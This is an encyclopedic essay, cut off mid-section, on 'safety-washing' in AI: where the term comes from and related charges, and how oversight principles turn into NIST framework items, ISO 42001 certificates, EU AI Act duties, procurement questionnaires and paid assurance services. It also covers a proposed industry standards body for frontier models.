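# Safety-washing in AI: how safety principles become checklists, compliance packages and paid services, and whether this reduces harm

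## What safety-washing is, and the words used with it

Safety-washing is the use of claims, documents or certificates to give an impression of safety that the underlying work does not support. In artificial intelligence (AI), critics direct the charge mostly at companies that build or sell AI systems, and at the consultants, auditors and software firms that sell assurance to those companies. Since the mid-2010s, governments, companies and researchers have written many statements of principle saying that AI should be fair, transparent, safe and subject to human oversight. These principles have no effect until someone turns them into questions a buyer can ask a seller, tests an engineer can run or records an inspector can read, and a sizeable industry now sells this service. Critics who speak of safety-washing suspect that it often doesn't reduce harm.

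### Where the word comes from

The word "safety-washing" is modeled on "greenwashing", which the environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined in 1986. According to *What Is Greenwashing?*, by the American environmental group NRDC, Westerveld was a student when he visited a hotel in Fiji that asked guests to reuse towels for the planet's sake. The request also saved the hotel money, and the hotel was expanding next to sensitive island ecosystems.

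Adam Scholl applied the idea to AI in *Safetywashing* (2022), a short post on LessWrong, a forum whose members have long discussed AI risk. Scholl's first example is a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California. Chevron, the oil company that owns it, spends little on its upkeep and many millions on television advertisements that present it as evidence of environmental stewardship. (The figures come from a book hostile to Chevron, and Scholl admits in a footnote that they may be misleading, though the preserve and the advertisements exist.) Scholl also discusses the hotel towel signs, guessing that they do slightly more good than harm and that some of the people who put them up earnestly care. But hotels might care less about water if utilities were cheaper, and Chevron might care less about the El Segundo Blue butterfly if environmental regulation were cheaper.

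Scholl expected the same incentives in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. As the field drew more money and attention, more people would gain by presenting their projects as friendlier to alignment than they were. The post's one example is a start-up that planned to train models to use every software interface in the world and advertised this as the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl guessed that the project did harm, but knew only what was on its website. This is thin evidence, but the post was meant to supply a name, because Scholl thought people could avoid a thing more easily once they had a word for it. Scholl may not have been the first to use the term, since a commenter recalled hearing it often among people working on AI ethics in 2018.

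Lizka Vaintrob wrote *Beware safety-washing* (2023) before noticing Scholl's post. It defines the term more directly, as misleading people into thinking that a product or practice is safe, or that a company gives safety high priority. Safety work is hard and may be costly, so a company has reason to overstate how much it does. It might adopt whichever definition of safety suits it, or use "safety" to mean that its product is unbiased or polite. It might set up a safety team and promote it to the press, but give it little power. Vaintrob also lists spreading the view that worries about AI safety are crazy. This example fits poorly with the others, because someone who mocks a danger isn't usually claiming to have dealt with it.

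Vaintrob expects safety-washing to do four kinds of damage, but offers no data for any of them. People would lose track of what matters, work for or invest in companies they would otherwise avoid, and neglect other precautions because they feel secure. A company that already has credit for safety would also lose a reason to earn it. If this last point is right, safety-washing can be worse than saying nothing about safety, because it removes pressure that would otherwise have produced real work.

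Others soon applied the phrase to governments. AlgoSoc's *'Safety Washing' at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), from a Dutch research programme, criticised world leaders for lending legitimacy to the summit at Bletchley Park in England. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted the summit and also held an interview about AI with Elon Musk, whose own safety record AlgoSoc considered abysmal.

### Ethics washing, audit washing and AI washing

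Ethics washing is an older and broader charge than safety-washing. Ben Green, in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021), defines it as adopting the language of ethics to reduce public scrutiny and avoid regulation that would demand real concessions. Green quotes an ethnographer of Silicon Valley who routinely heard people at "ethics" events describe ethics as self-regulation that would stave off government regulation. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, contrasts ethics as a reputational asset with ethics as a binding constraint. The philosopher Edward Harcourt, in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (2026), likens the practice to getting a clean bill of health from a dishonest doctor. A company can ethics-wash by talking about dignity or the common good without mentioning danger. Safety-washing involves a narrower claim, that some harm is unlikely or that someone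 is working to prevent it, which an outsider can in principle check against the facts.

An audit examines a system or organisation against stated criteria, and audit washing is the use of a weak or irrelevant audit to look accountable. In the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), Goodman and Tréhu warn that an inadequate audit can excuse the harms it should reduce. They give the example of the US Federal Trade Commission, which often settles privacy cases on condition that the company obtain an outside assessment of its privacy programme. Assessors measure the company against its own goals, which is less demanding than using an outside standard. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although several courts had ruled against its services in the same period, in cases suggesting, among other things, that it had broken federal wiretapping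 law.

Even a severe audit can become audit washing. Facebook, now Meta, commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018, and two years later the auditors published 89 pages of sharp criticism. But nothing obliged the company to act, and its chief operating officer said it would not make every change they called for. Goodman and Tréhu accept that the auditors were independent but still see a risk of audit washing. The risk is greater when a company audits itself. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) write in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that internal auditing "easily becomes safety-washing".

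AI washing is exaggerating how much a product or business uses AI, or what that AI can do, rather than how safe it is. Elsayed (2026), in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, gives the examples of a firm that relabels an ordinary rules-based workflow as "AI-powered" and another that advertises a service as fully autonomous while people do part of the work. Investors are common victims. Fortune (2026) reports that a short seller accused the data-engineering firm Innodata in early 2024 of exaggerating the role of AI in its business, after which its share price fell 30% and shareholders brought a class action. In 2026 the press also began to use "AI washing" to describe employers blaming AI for layoffs that had other causes. Scholars don't always separate the terms in the same way. Elsayed counts an ethics pledge with no policy, board or audits behind it as a type of AI washing,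 while most writers would call it ethics washing. A single claim can also be both AI washing and safety-washing. A firm that boasts of "99% accuracy", for example, may be exaggerating both what its system can do and how safe it is to rely on.

### A working test

Three conditions distinguish safety-washing from mere boasting or failure. Someone makes a claim about safety, openly or by implication. Someone else relies on it, as when a buyer signs a contract or a regulator turns its attention elsewhere. And the work behind the claim, such as tests, staffing and design changes, does not support it.

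Suppose a vendor tells a hospital that outside experts have tested its software for sorting emergency patients. The hospital buys the software because of this claim, but no such test took place. This example meets all three conditions, though it could equally be called a lie. Real disputes are rarely this clear. In October 2026 eight US states sued OpenAI, alleging that it had deceived consumers about the safety of ChatGPT, particularly for children. The consultant Mark Neely (2026) points out in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* that the states' case is about what the company said about the model and does not depend on the model being dangerous. The allegations were untested when Neely wrote.

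Suppose the hospital asks whether the software misses heart attacks, and the vendor, which has done no work on that question, replies with a genuine certificate for keeping patient records secure. Everything on the certificate is true, but the hospital takes it as reassurance about heart attacks. The product-testing company UL calls the environmental version of this the "sin of irrelevance". Its stock example is the label "CFC-free", which gives shoppers no reason to prefer one product to another because an international treaty already bans CFCs. The test therefore has to cover what the audience could reasonably take a claim to mean, as well as its wording.

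Missing proof is not enough to establish safety-washing. The marketing firm TerraChoice once counted it as a form of greenwashing, and found it in 70% of the products it examined. The business outlet Trellis objected that a company that fails to prove a valid claim has not misled anyone. The objection holds for AI too, because a developer that publishes no test results may have run excellent tests. Its secrecy is a reason for suspicion, but outsiders do not yet know whether the third condition is met.

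A sincere measure that does not work is harder to classify. Suppose the vendor has nurses review every recommendation the software makes, believes the review works and advertises it. The nurses are short of time and approve nearly everything. This meets the three conditions for safety-washing, though many people would call it only a mistake. If the vendor had not advertised the review, it would be a failed safety measure but not safety-washing, because the vendor would have made no claim.

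A safety measure can be useful even when a firm profits from it, just as a towel sign can save water while lowering a hotel's laundry bill. For example, a firm might sell a tool that does find certain errors in patient-sorting software. The problem starts when the firm goes from saying that the tool finds these errors to saying that it makes the software safe. Chevron's preserve has a similar problem, because two acres for butterflies may be a good thing but are very poor evidence about the oil company as a whole. By this standard, a modestly worded towel sign is not greenwashing, although Westerveld and Scholl both treat such signs as greenwashing.

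### Whether the washer must mean it

Whether the case of the overworked nurses counts as washing depends on whether washing requires intent, and writers disagree about that. The technologist Robin Berjon treats ethics washing as deliberate, and coins "ethicswishing" for people who sincerely believe that a commitment to ethics and an understanding of technology equip them for the job. Green's definition also includes a purpose, since one adopts the language of ethics *in order to* escape scrutiny.

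Financial supervisors in the European Union, by contrast, do not require intent in their definition of greenwashing. They define it as sustainability claims that do not clearly and fairly reflect the underlying facts, and *ESAs put forward common understanding of greenwashing and warn on risks* (2023) adds that misleading claims can be intentional or unintentional. The *Final Report on Greenwashing* (2024) from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, says that intent, negligence and poor checking may make an offence worse. Vaintrob cites a Forbes article that similarly sorts washers into the ignorant, the well-meaning who made a mistake, those who stretch the truth and those who brazenly lie.

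There are good practical reasons to define safety-washing by the impression a claim gives, as the supervisors do, rather than by intent. The hospital's patients are no better off because the vendor was sincere. Outsiders rarely know a company's motives, and its engineers may know that a test is weak while its sales staff do not. However, "washing" is an accusation, and using it for both fraud and honest failure is unfair to companies that failed honestly. This use may also lead careful companies to publish less. On balance, it seems better to call a claim safety-washing if it gives an unsupported impression and to judge its seriousness by intent, provided that critics say whether they have shown intent or only the unsupported impression.

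Critics can be careless too. *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (Bietti, 2020) describes the opposite fault, "ethics bashing", in which people grow so used to hollow talk of ethics that they dismiss ethics altogether. Harcourt adds that we can whitewash ourselves by blaming AI.

### How "safety" has widened

Any charge of safety-washing depends on what "safety" means, and that meaning has been changing. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that words for harm come to cover more over time. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant deliberate, repeated aggression by a child against a weaker one. It later came to include single and unintended acts, which Haslam calls vertical creep because the threshold drops. The word also came to cover adults at work and conduct online, which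 he calls horizontal creep because it applies to new kinds of cases.

Fearnley and Habli trace how the meaning of "safety" in AI has widened from its meaning in safety science, the engineering discipline behind the international safety standards for cars and industrial control systems. In safety science, a system is safe if it causes no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment, where risk combines the likelihood of a harm and its severity. In AI the word has widened horizontally, to other kinds of harm. These include biased decisions and damage to democracy, both of which the British government's AI Safety Institute counted as relevant to safety, and human extinction caused by a future system. It has also widened vertically, to less severe harms such as anxiety, emotional dependence on chatbots and exposure to offensive language. After the Bletchley summit, the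 Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun".

Fearnley and Habli do not judge whether the change is progress or decline. They say it makes people who assess risk look beyond technical faults. But they warn that blurring safety with other good properties can allow "safetywashing", which Richard Ren and colleagues define as passing off gains in a model's general ability as gains in safety.

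The wider meaning of "safety" makes an accusation of safety-washing easier to make and harder to prove. If a company filters insults out of its chatbot and announces that it invests heavily in safety, a critic who fears losing control of advanced AI will call this washing, and Vaintrob's list includes the tactic. The company can answer that many researchers use "safety" this way, and that some safety benchmarks score models on offensive language. The critic cannot appeal to the original meaning either, because by Fearnley and Habli's baseline, loss of control and insults are both later additions. To prove the accusation, the critic has to show which harm the audience had in mind and that the company's work does nothing to reduce it. The engineers' narrow definition would not settle the dispute either, because how much risk is "acceptable" is a value judgement that varies between industries.

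Fearnley and Habli think safety cases can help somewhat. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The practice began in the British nuclear industry more than sixty years ago. Anyone who writes a safety case must name the harms in question, so critics can check them.

### The vocabulary of compliance

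Most of what companies buy and sell as AI safety is simpler than a safety case, and its terms come from older trades. A restaurant kitchen has examples of nearly all of them. A **principle** is a general statement of what should be true, such as "The food we serve should be safe." A **control** is a specific measure for which the owner can show evidence, such as a cook checking the fridge temperature twice a day and recording it in a log. An **audit** is a comparison of the fridge and the log with the hygiene rules, done by the manager or an outside inspector. **Certification** is a formal statement by an outside body that the kitchen meets a standard.

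A **management-system standard** prescribes how an organisation plans, documents and reviews its work, but not what results it must achieve. Under such a standard, a restaurant owner must write a hygiene plan, put someone in charge of it and revise it when things go wrong, but no clause limits how many diners may fall ill. The restaurant can give a customer food poisoning and still meet the standard, provided that the staff record the event and review the plan. If the cook fills in the whole week's fridge temperatures on Friday afternoon, the log is complete but isn't based on daily readings. Sociologists call this kind of gap between formal records and actual practice decoupling.

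A **procurement questionnaire** is a list of questions a seller must answer before the buyer signs a contract. A school that wants the restaurant to cater its lunches may send one. A **conformity assessment** is the procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements before anyone sells it. Toy makers must do this in Europe.

This apparatus developed around AI within about a decade. Green's article, which opens the journal issue *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), cites an analysis of 36 prominent statements of AI principles, of which two date from 2014 and 16 from 2018. A broader review by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena counted 84 sets of ethics guidelines by 2019, none of them binding. In 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology issued a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC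 42001, a management-system standard for AI against which companies can be certified. The same year, New York City began to enforce a law requiring bias audits of hiring software. In 2024 the European Union adopted its AI Act, which requires conformity assessment for systems it classes as high-risk. The Act's preamble refers to ethics guidelines that an EU expert group wrote in 2019. Goodman and Tréhu observed that KPMG and Deloitte were already marketing audits of algorithms by 2022, before New York began enforcing its law or the EU adopted the Act.

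## From a principle to a checklist, a contract term and a paid service

Most published sets of AI principles include some version of the idea that people should monitor a system after its release, so that they notice harm and correct it. Hardly anyone disagrees, which makes this a convenient example of how a principle becomes something a company can buy. Suppose an update makes the hospital software from the earlier example rank some heart attacks too low when it sorts emergency patients. Somebody ought to notice within days, and then fix the software or switch it off.

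### The principle and the NIST framework

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. Under the revised text, people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which the Biden White House published in 2022 as non-binding guidance, states more bluntly that the outcomes of testing and monitoring should include "the possibility of not deploying the system or removing a system from use".

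Both documents are meant to reduce harm, and both allow for a drastic remedy. Neither specifies who should do the monitoring, how often, or what records they should keep. A hospital could not use either one to check whether its vendor complies, and the vendor could endorse both without changing anything.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) turned such ideas into something closer to a work plan. Its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework sorts the work into four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage). Monitoring a released system falls mostly under Manage. An organisation that follows item 4.1 of Manage carries out a monitoring plan that includes ways to collect and evaluate user reports, as well as arrangements for appeal, override, decommissioning, incident response and recovery. Under item 2.4, it also assigns responsibility for deactivating a system whose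 results don't fit its intended use.

This is progress for the hospital, because the vendor would need a channel through which nurses can report odd rankings and an engineer with the authority to withdraw the update. Item 1.1 also preserves the option of not deploying, since it has the organisation decide whether development or deployment should go ahead at all. But NIST leaves risk tolerance to each organisation, so the vendor decides how many missed heart attacks are too many. NIST could hardly set a single tolerance in a document meant for banks and schools as well as hospitals, but this means a vendor with a high tolerance can follow the whole framework faithfully. NIST also publishes a companion playbook of suggested actions and warns readers that it is not a checklist, but plenty of software firms have turned it into one.

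### The management standard

ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI, adds an outside check. A company that wants the certificate must decide what to monitor, how and how often, and keep evidence of the monitoring. One of the 38 controls in the standard's annex calls for the company to document what a system needs in operation, including at least performance monitoring, repairs, updates and support. The company may leave out a control if it records a justification. The company audits itself, its managers review the results, and a certification body then inspects the whole arrangement, usually returning every year.

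The certificate applies to a management system, not a product. The company chooses which of its offices and products that system covers, so the hospital has to read the scope statement to find out whether the patient-sorting software is included.

What has to be corrected has also changed to a "nonconformity", the standard's word for a failure to meet a requirement, and the company sets many of the requirements itself. Suppose the vendor has planned to check average accuracy once a month, and the average holds steady while the software gets worse at recognising heart attacks in women. The vendor has done what it planned, so on that point there is no nonconformity to correct. The standard also requires companies to assess how their systems may affect people and society. A good auditor could use that clause to ask why nobody looked at women separately, but a hurried one could accept the monthly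 log.

### The European law

Article 72 of the EU AI Act makes the principle a legal duty for providers, the companies that develop an AI system or sell it under their own name. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used to sort emergency patients, must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its lifetime. They must base this work on a written plan, which becomes part of the technical documentation and which an inspector can demand. Other articles set a deadline for reporting serious incidents, generally 15 days, and require providers to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules.

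The Act's definition of post-market monitoring keeps the original purpose of finding out whether the provider must act at once to correct or prevent something. But the data that providers collect under Article 72 should also let them "evaluate the continuous compliance" of a system with the Act's requirements. Lawmakers chose these requirements, which cover matters such as data quality, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight, because they expected them to reduce harm. A compliant system can still cause harm. For example, the software might stay within its declared accuracy overall but make far more errors at a hospital with unusually old patients.

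The original Article 72 required the European Commission to adopt a binding template by 2 February 2026, with a list of elements for every plan. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed that power and instead requires the Commission to publish guidance, including a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. Lawmakers reasoned that providers should have more flexibility to fit the monitoring to their own organisation. A vendor can now design its plan around heart attacks, but if it is careless it can use whatever it already measures.

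The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed most duties for high-risk systems, which were about to apply. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The monitoring duty in Article 72 is outside the postponed chapter, but the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk are inside it, so the duty appears to cover no systems until December 2027.

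Even then, the rules will not cover the many systems already on sale by the starting date, unless their makers significantly change the design. The exemption also covers new copies of the same model. Providers of systems intended for public authorities, which probably include some hospital software, have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

### The questionnaire, the contract and the package

Buyers mostly encounter the principle as a question on a form. American universities use the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit, a long spreadsheet that sellers fill in before a purchase. Its fourth version includes questions about AI, such as whether the seller can promptly disable the product's AI features after an incident and whether it can promptly turn them back on. A "no" to the first question would be important for a university hospital to know, but a "yes" would be much less informative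 because it doesn't show who would notice the incident or how many patients would be affected before someone disabled the features. Buyers have also often decided to buy something by the time they send out the form, and no longer ask whether AI should do the job at all.

Sellers receive many of these forms and want to save effort. Vanta, an American compliance software firm, sells a tool that uses AI to draft answers from a company's policies and its answers to earlier questionnaires. The drafts may well be accurate, but only as summaries of what the company has written about itself.

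A contract can give the answers some force. The hospital could require the vendor to report any incident within 48 hours and to let the hospital test each update, and could reserve the right to cancel if the vendor fails to do either. European public buyers can start from model clauses for buying AI, published by a group that the Commission supports, with a full version for high-risk systems and a light one for the rest. A contract gives the buyer a remedy, usually money or termination. The patients, who suffer the harm, are not parties to the contract and will seldom see it.

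Finally, companies sell ready-made services for putting the principles into practice. Gilbert, Brożek and Brożek (2023), in *Beyond Bias and Compliance*, cite Credo AI, whose software helps companies assess their AI governance risks. They argue that people treat a team's use of such a service as compliance with the rules, and compliance as a good sign that the AI behaves well. Both steps are doubtful, since a team can use the software badly and an AI system can satisfy the rules and still do harm. They also object that checklists are static, while engineers retrain many AI systems regularly. Gilbert and colleagues had a rival product to sell, an ethics platform called daios, and their map of the vendors is now three years old, but the objection doesn't depend on either fact.

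A seller may also add requirements that are not in the law. Compliance Kit, a little-known seller of compliance documents, lists the "required" content of a monitoring plan under Article 72(1), including a monitoring methodology and a reporting frequency. Article 72(1) requires only that providers establish and document a monitoring system in proportion to the technology and its risks, and mentions neither item. The additions are sensible enough, and vendors who lack an official template may welcome them. But customers will probably mistake them for the law, and a customer who believes that the law requires regular reports may put its effort into the reports.

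### A middle way: Ethics as a Service

Each stage makes the principle easier to check and, usually, less responsive to the case at hand. Jessica Morley and colleagues described this trade-off in *Ethics as a Service* (2021). They had earlier reviewed tools for putting AI ethics into practice and found nearly all of them either too strict to take account of context or too flexible. A company can interpret a flexible tool to suit itself, which leaves room for ethics washing.

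The alternative proposed by Morley and colleagues is modelled on cloud computing. Giving engineers a list of principles and leaving them to it is like renting bare machines, where the customer does everything else itself. Handing ethics over to an outside firm is like renting finished software, where the customer controls almost nothing. Morley and colleagues want something in between, like renting a platform that the supplier maintains and the customer builds on. An independent, multidisciplinary board would write an ethical code for the particular company, the company's own staff would choose the tools and do the work, and outside auditors would check the process repeatedly.

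For the patient-sorting software, the board might include emergency doctors and former patients, who would decide which errors matter most. The engineers would then work out how to detect those errors, and the auditor would check that they had looked for them. This would restore much of what was lost when the principle became a checklist, because people who know about heart attacks would choose which errors to look for and the engineers could still use their own judgment about how to find them.

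The case is theoretical, however, and the paper has no data on whether companies that work this way do less harm. If the company appoints and pays the board's members, they may write a code that the company finds comfortable, and a small firm may not be able to afford a board at all. The paper's title would also fit much commercial software in which the customer ticks boxes and leaves the thinking to the supplier, an arrangement the paper argues against.

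Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, proposes a different middle way for the largest models. Developers make many value judgements that read like technical method. For example, when OpenAI tested what its GPT-6 Astra model was capable of, it counted refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done what it declined to do. This is a cautious choice, and another developer could make the opposite one. Martino Lena wants the Commission's AI Office to keep a public list of the points at which developers make such judgements. Each developer would have to state its judgement at each point, but the regulator would not dictate the answer. If such a list covered monitoring, a vendor might have to disclose how many missed heart attacks it would tolerate before withdrawing an update. The NIST framework leaves that number to the vendor, and a buyer may never learn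 it.

### Why companies buy

Public purchasing creates much of the demand. In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies spend money, issued two memoranda on AI. M-25-21 gave agencies a year to apply minimum practices to "high-impact" AI, including testing before use, an impact assessment and continued monitoring. An agency that can't meet them must stop using the system, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. This rule binds the agency, not the seller. M-25-22 covers purchases and requires agencies to write contracts that let them monitor a system's performance and risks.

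A third memorandum, M-26-04, followed in December 2025. It requires contracts for large language models to oblige sellers to meet principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". A seller's compliance team therefore has to prepare evidence about political slant for the same customer that wants evidence about harm, and may well use the same staff and software for both.

British guidance is less demanding. A procurement policy note, PPN 017, suggests questions that public buyers can ask bidders, such as whether their service uses AI. Even this question creates work for bidders, because those who answer yes should expect to explain how they manage the risks.

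In Europe, the strongest reason to buy will be a legal presumption. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested and cited in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows one, authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers, though they can still show that the system breaks the law. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* describes the standards' purpose as making it easier to turn legal requirements into concrete processes and workflows. The EU gave the slow preparation of these standards as one reason for the postponement.

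The presumption is more valuable because providers will carry out their own conformity assessments for most uses on the high-risk list, including hiring and credit scoring. Outside bodies will mainly assess biometric systems, such as face recognition, and products such as medical devices, for which other laws may already require an outside assessment.

ISO/IEC 42001 does not give a company the AI Act's presumption of conformity, although sellers often advertise it as preparation for the Act. European standards bodies are writing a separate quality-management standard, partly because the Act regulates particular systems, while ISO/IEC 42001 covers the organisation as a whole. A company may learn useful habits from ISO certification, but it would be a mistake to buy the certificate as proof of compliance with the Act.

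The Code of Practice, which developers of general-purpose models can sign to show how they meet their own duties under the Act, has caused similar confusion. The Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026, so the postponement for high-risk systems did not suspend the whole law. According to the preamble to the July 2026 regulation, developers may rely on a code that the authorities have assessed as adequate, but the code has "limited legal effect" and grants no presumption of conformity, contrary to Martino Lena's description of the Code as creating a presumption of compliance.

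Some American states have instead offered companies a legal defence. Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act, in force since January 2026, gives one to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, as first passed, had a comparable defence for companies that found and fixed a violation while following NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001, but the legislature postponed the law before it took effect.

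Such laws help vendors sell "NIST-aligned" packages, which now offer some protection in court as well as some help with risk. But the laws also restore part of the original principle, because in Texas written policies are not enough for this defence and the company must also have found the problem. Much depends on how closely prosecutors and courts examine what "substantially complying" means.

### Who sells, and who pays

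A company usually pays for its own audit and for help preparing for it. Consultancies such as Deloitte and KPMG charge for writing policies and preparing the company for audits. Software firms charge a subscription to store the evidence, and one of them, Delve, has been accused of fabricating it. Certification bodies charge for the certification audit. Auditors who examine hiring software under New York City's law also depend on fees from the companies involved.

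Some of the software monitors AI systems as well as storing documents. Gilbert and colleagues discuss one firm, Arthur, whose platform tracks whether deployed models perform as expected. Of all the products in the trade, this type is the closest to the principle that people should monitor a system after release. But Gilbert and colleagues point out that a tool that flags a problem does not fix it, and often does not explain why it arose. If Arthur's platform showed that the patient-sorting software had started to miss heart attacks, someone at the vendor would still have to find the cause, and someone would have to be willing to turn the software off in the meantime.

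The EU has kept the usual arrangement, in which companies pay their own assessors, even where it supervises AI systems itself. Under the July 2026 regulation, the AI Office is responsible for checking certain high-risk systems before they go on sale if the law requires an outside assessment. These are chiefly systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Commission assigns the checks to notified bodies, which are organisations that governments have designated to assess products, and the provider pays the notified body directly. Unlike in the usual arrangement, the Commission can immediately withdraw the work from a body that does it badly. This could matter a good deal, since experiments in other industries suggest that auditors report differently depending on who chooses and pays them.

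Evaluators test the models themselves. Their trade grew quickly in 2026, and *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes a race to become the evaluator that companies and government trust. METR, a research non-profit that investigated a security incident involving OpenAI's agents, takes no funding from the leading developers but has drawn criticism for its personal ties to them. At least one of its employees recently came from Anthropic. Companies answer that the field has always been small and that people who have worked on the models are well placed to test them.

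Booz Allen, a large defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI for its clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many evaluations concentrate on performance and leave out things like how often a model introduces software vulnerabilities. Syphard has a competing service to sell, but his complaint is plausible because some evaluation methods began as a way to market new models' capabilities.

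Unlike these sellers, insurers lose money when the harm they insure against occurs. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched publicly in 2025, wrote AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The standard covers areas including security, safety and reliability, and combines a review of a company's controls with repeated technical tests of the agent. The start-up also arranges insurance against the agent's failures, so it should expect to pay claims if it certifies careless firms.

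That is a better incentive than most certifiers have, but it applies only to losses the policy covers. A vendor that loses a lawsuit may make a claim, but a patient who waited too long because of a bad ranking, and never learned why, will not sue, so the insurer will pay nothing. The start-up also needs customers, and it would attract few with a standard that most applicants fail.

Estimates of the size of this market come largely from firms that sell into it or sell forecasts about it, and the estimates rarely cover the same things. Gilbert and colleagues called AI ethics "an underserved market" in a paper addressed partly to investors. Such statements are best read as part of the sales effort.

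### A standards body for the largest models

In 2026 the leading AI developers proposed setting standards for their own industry, as NIST, ISO and the EU already do. Their model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. The industry funds FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. A contributor to Lawfare, a legal affairs site, suggested a federally supervised equivalent for AI in April. Google took up the idea in June, and in July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for such a body in a personal essay.

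Hassabis wanted the developers to fund the AI watchdog he proposed. Its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community, Fortune (2026) reported, and the body would write and run the tests for advanced models. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said that developers would at first hand over their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and that he hoped the body could be operating before the end of the year.

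Developers did not all want the same kind of oversight. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, preferred a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a model's release from the first day. The difference affects how a principle is put into practice, because an agency that can block a release keeps the option of not deploying, while a voluntary body keeps it only as long as its members agree.

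An article from the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, argued that the choice of institutional form "was never the hard part" and that a FINRA-like body reporting to the SEC could be a reasonable answer. By September, however, the proposed supervision had been dropped. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Gold (2026) adds in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

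Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported, from unnamed sources, that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, under the tentative name Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The most detailed retelling, 李's Chinese-language article *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (2026), says the body would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors.

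Some of this would be an improvement. The same incident can look serious in one company's report and trivial in another's, and common reporting rules would make the reports comparable. Specifying what a voluntary commitment requires would also make it harder for a developer to redefine it later. But the body's founders would write the rules for their own conduct and accredit the people who check it. They have also copied FINRA's structure without the federal supervision FINRA is under. 李 reports worries that the standards could become a barrier to competitors, especially open-source developers, who might have little say in writing them. One person who had worked with an earlier industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, doubted that such bodies solve much, since companies and policymakers sometimes create an institution as their response to public concern.

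In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, called for outside evaluation to have measurement standards, channels for reporting failed safety checks to outsiders, a duty to fix what evaluators find, and a clear division of responsibilities. Without these, evaluation could end up as "a checkbox exercise". The planned body might supply the standards and reporting channels. The duty to fix problems is harder, because someone has to be able to impose it on a developer that would rather release the model. When the plan became public in September, the body's enforcement powers were still undefined. The founders also had not settled who would have to join or whether the body would test models itself.

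## Why a procedure can survive while its purpose is lost

Critics who speak of safety-washing seldom set out their argument in full, but most versions of it come down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Buyers cannot observe how safe an AI system is.
2. They therefore rely on signs of safety, such as certificates, audit reports and answers to questionnaires.
3. Signs cost less to produce than safety.
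4. Sellers compete on cost.
5. So the signs drift away from safety.

If this argument is right, the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could run smoothly and honestly for years, with accredited auditors and punctual reports, without making the public any safer. The theories behind the argument are mostly older than the AI industry and come from research on schools, hospitals, courts and building sites. They support some of its premises better than others and help show where it fails.

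### What buyers can and cannot see

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, place organisations on a continuum by how easily outsiders can judge what they produce. Firms at one end use routine methods to make things that customers can inspect, and they succeed largely by being efficient. Schools, research units and government offices are at the other end because their methods are uncertain and their results are hard to appraise. They succeed by looking the way people expect them to. Carmakers are closer to the first end, since customers and governments can examine each car and discredit a bad one in court, which is harder to do with a high school graduate.

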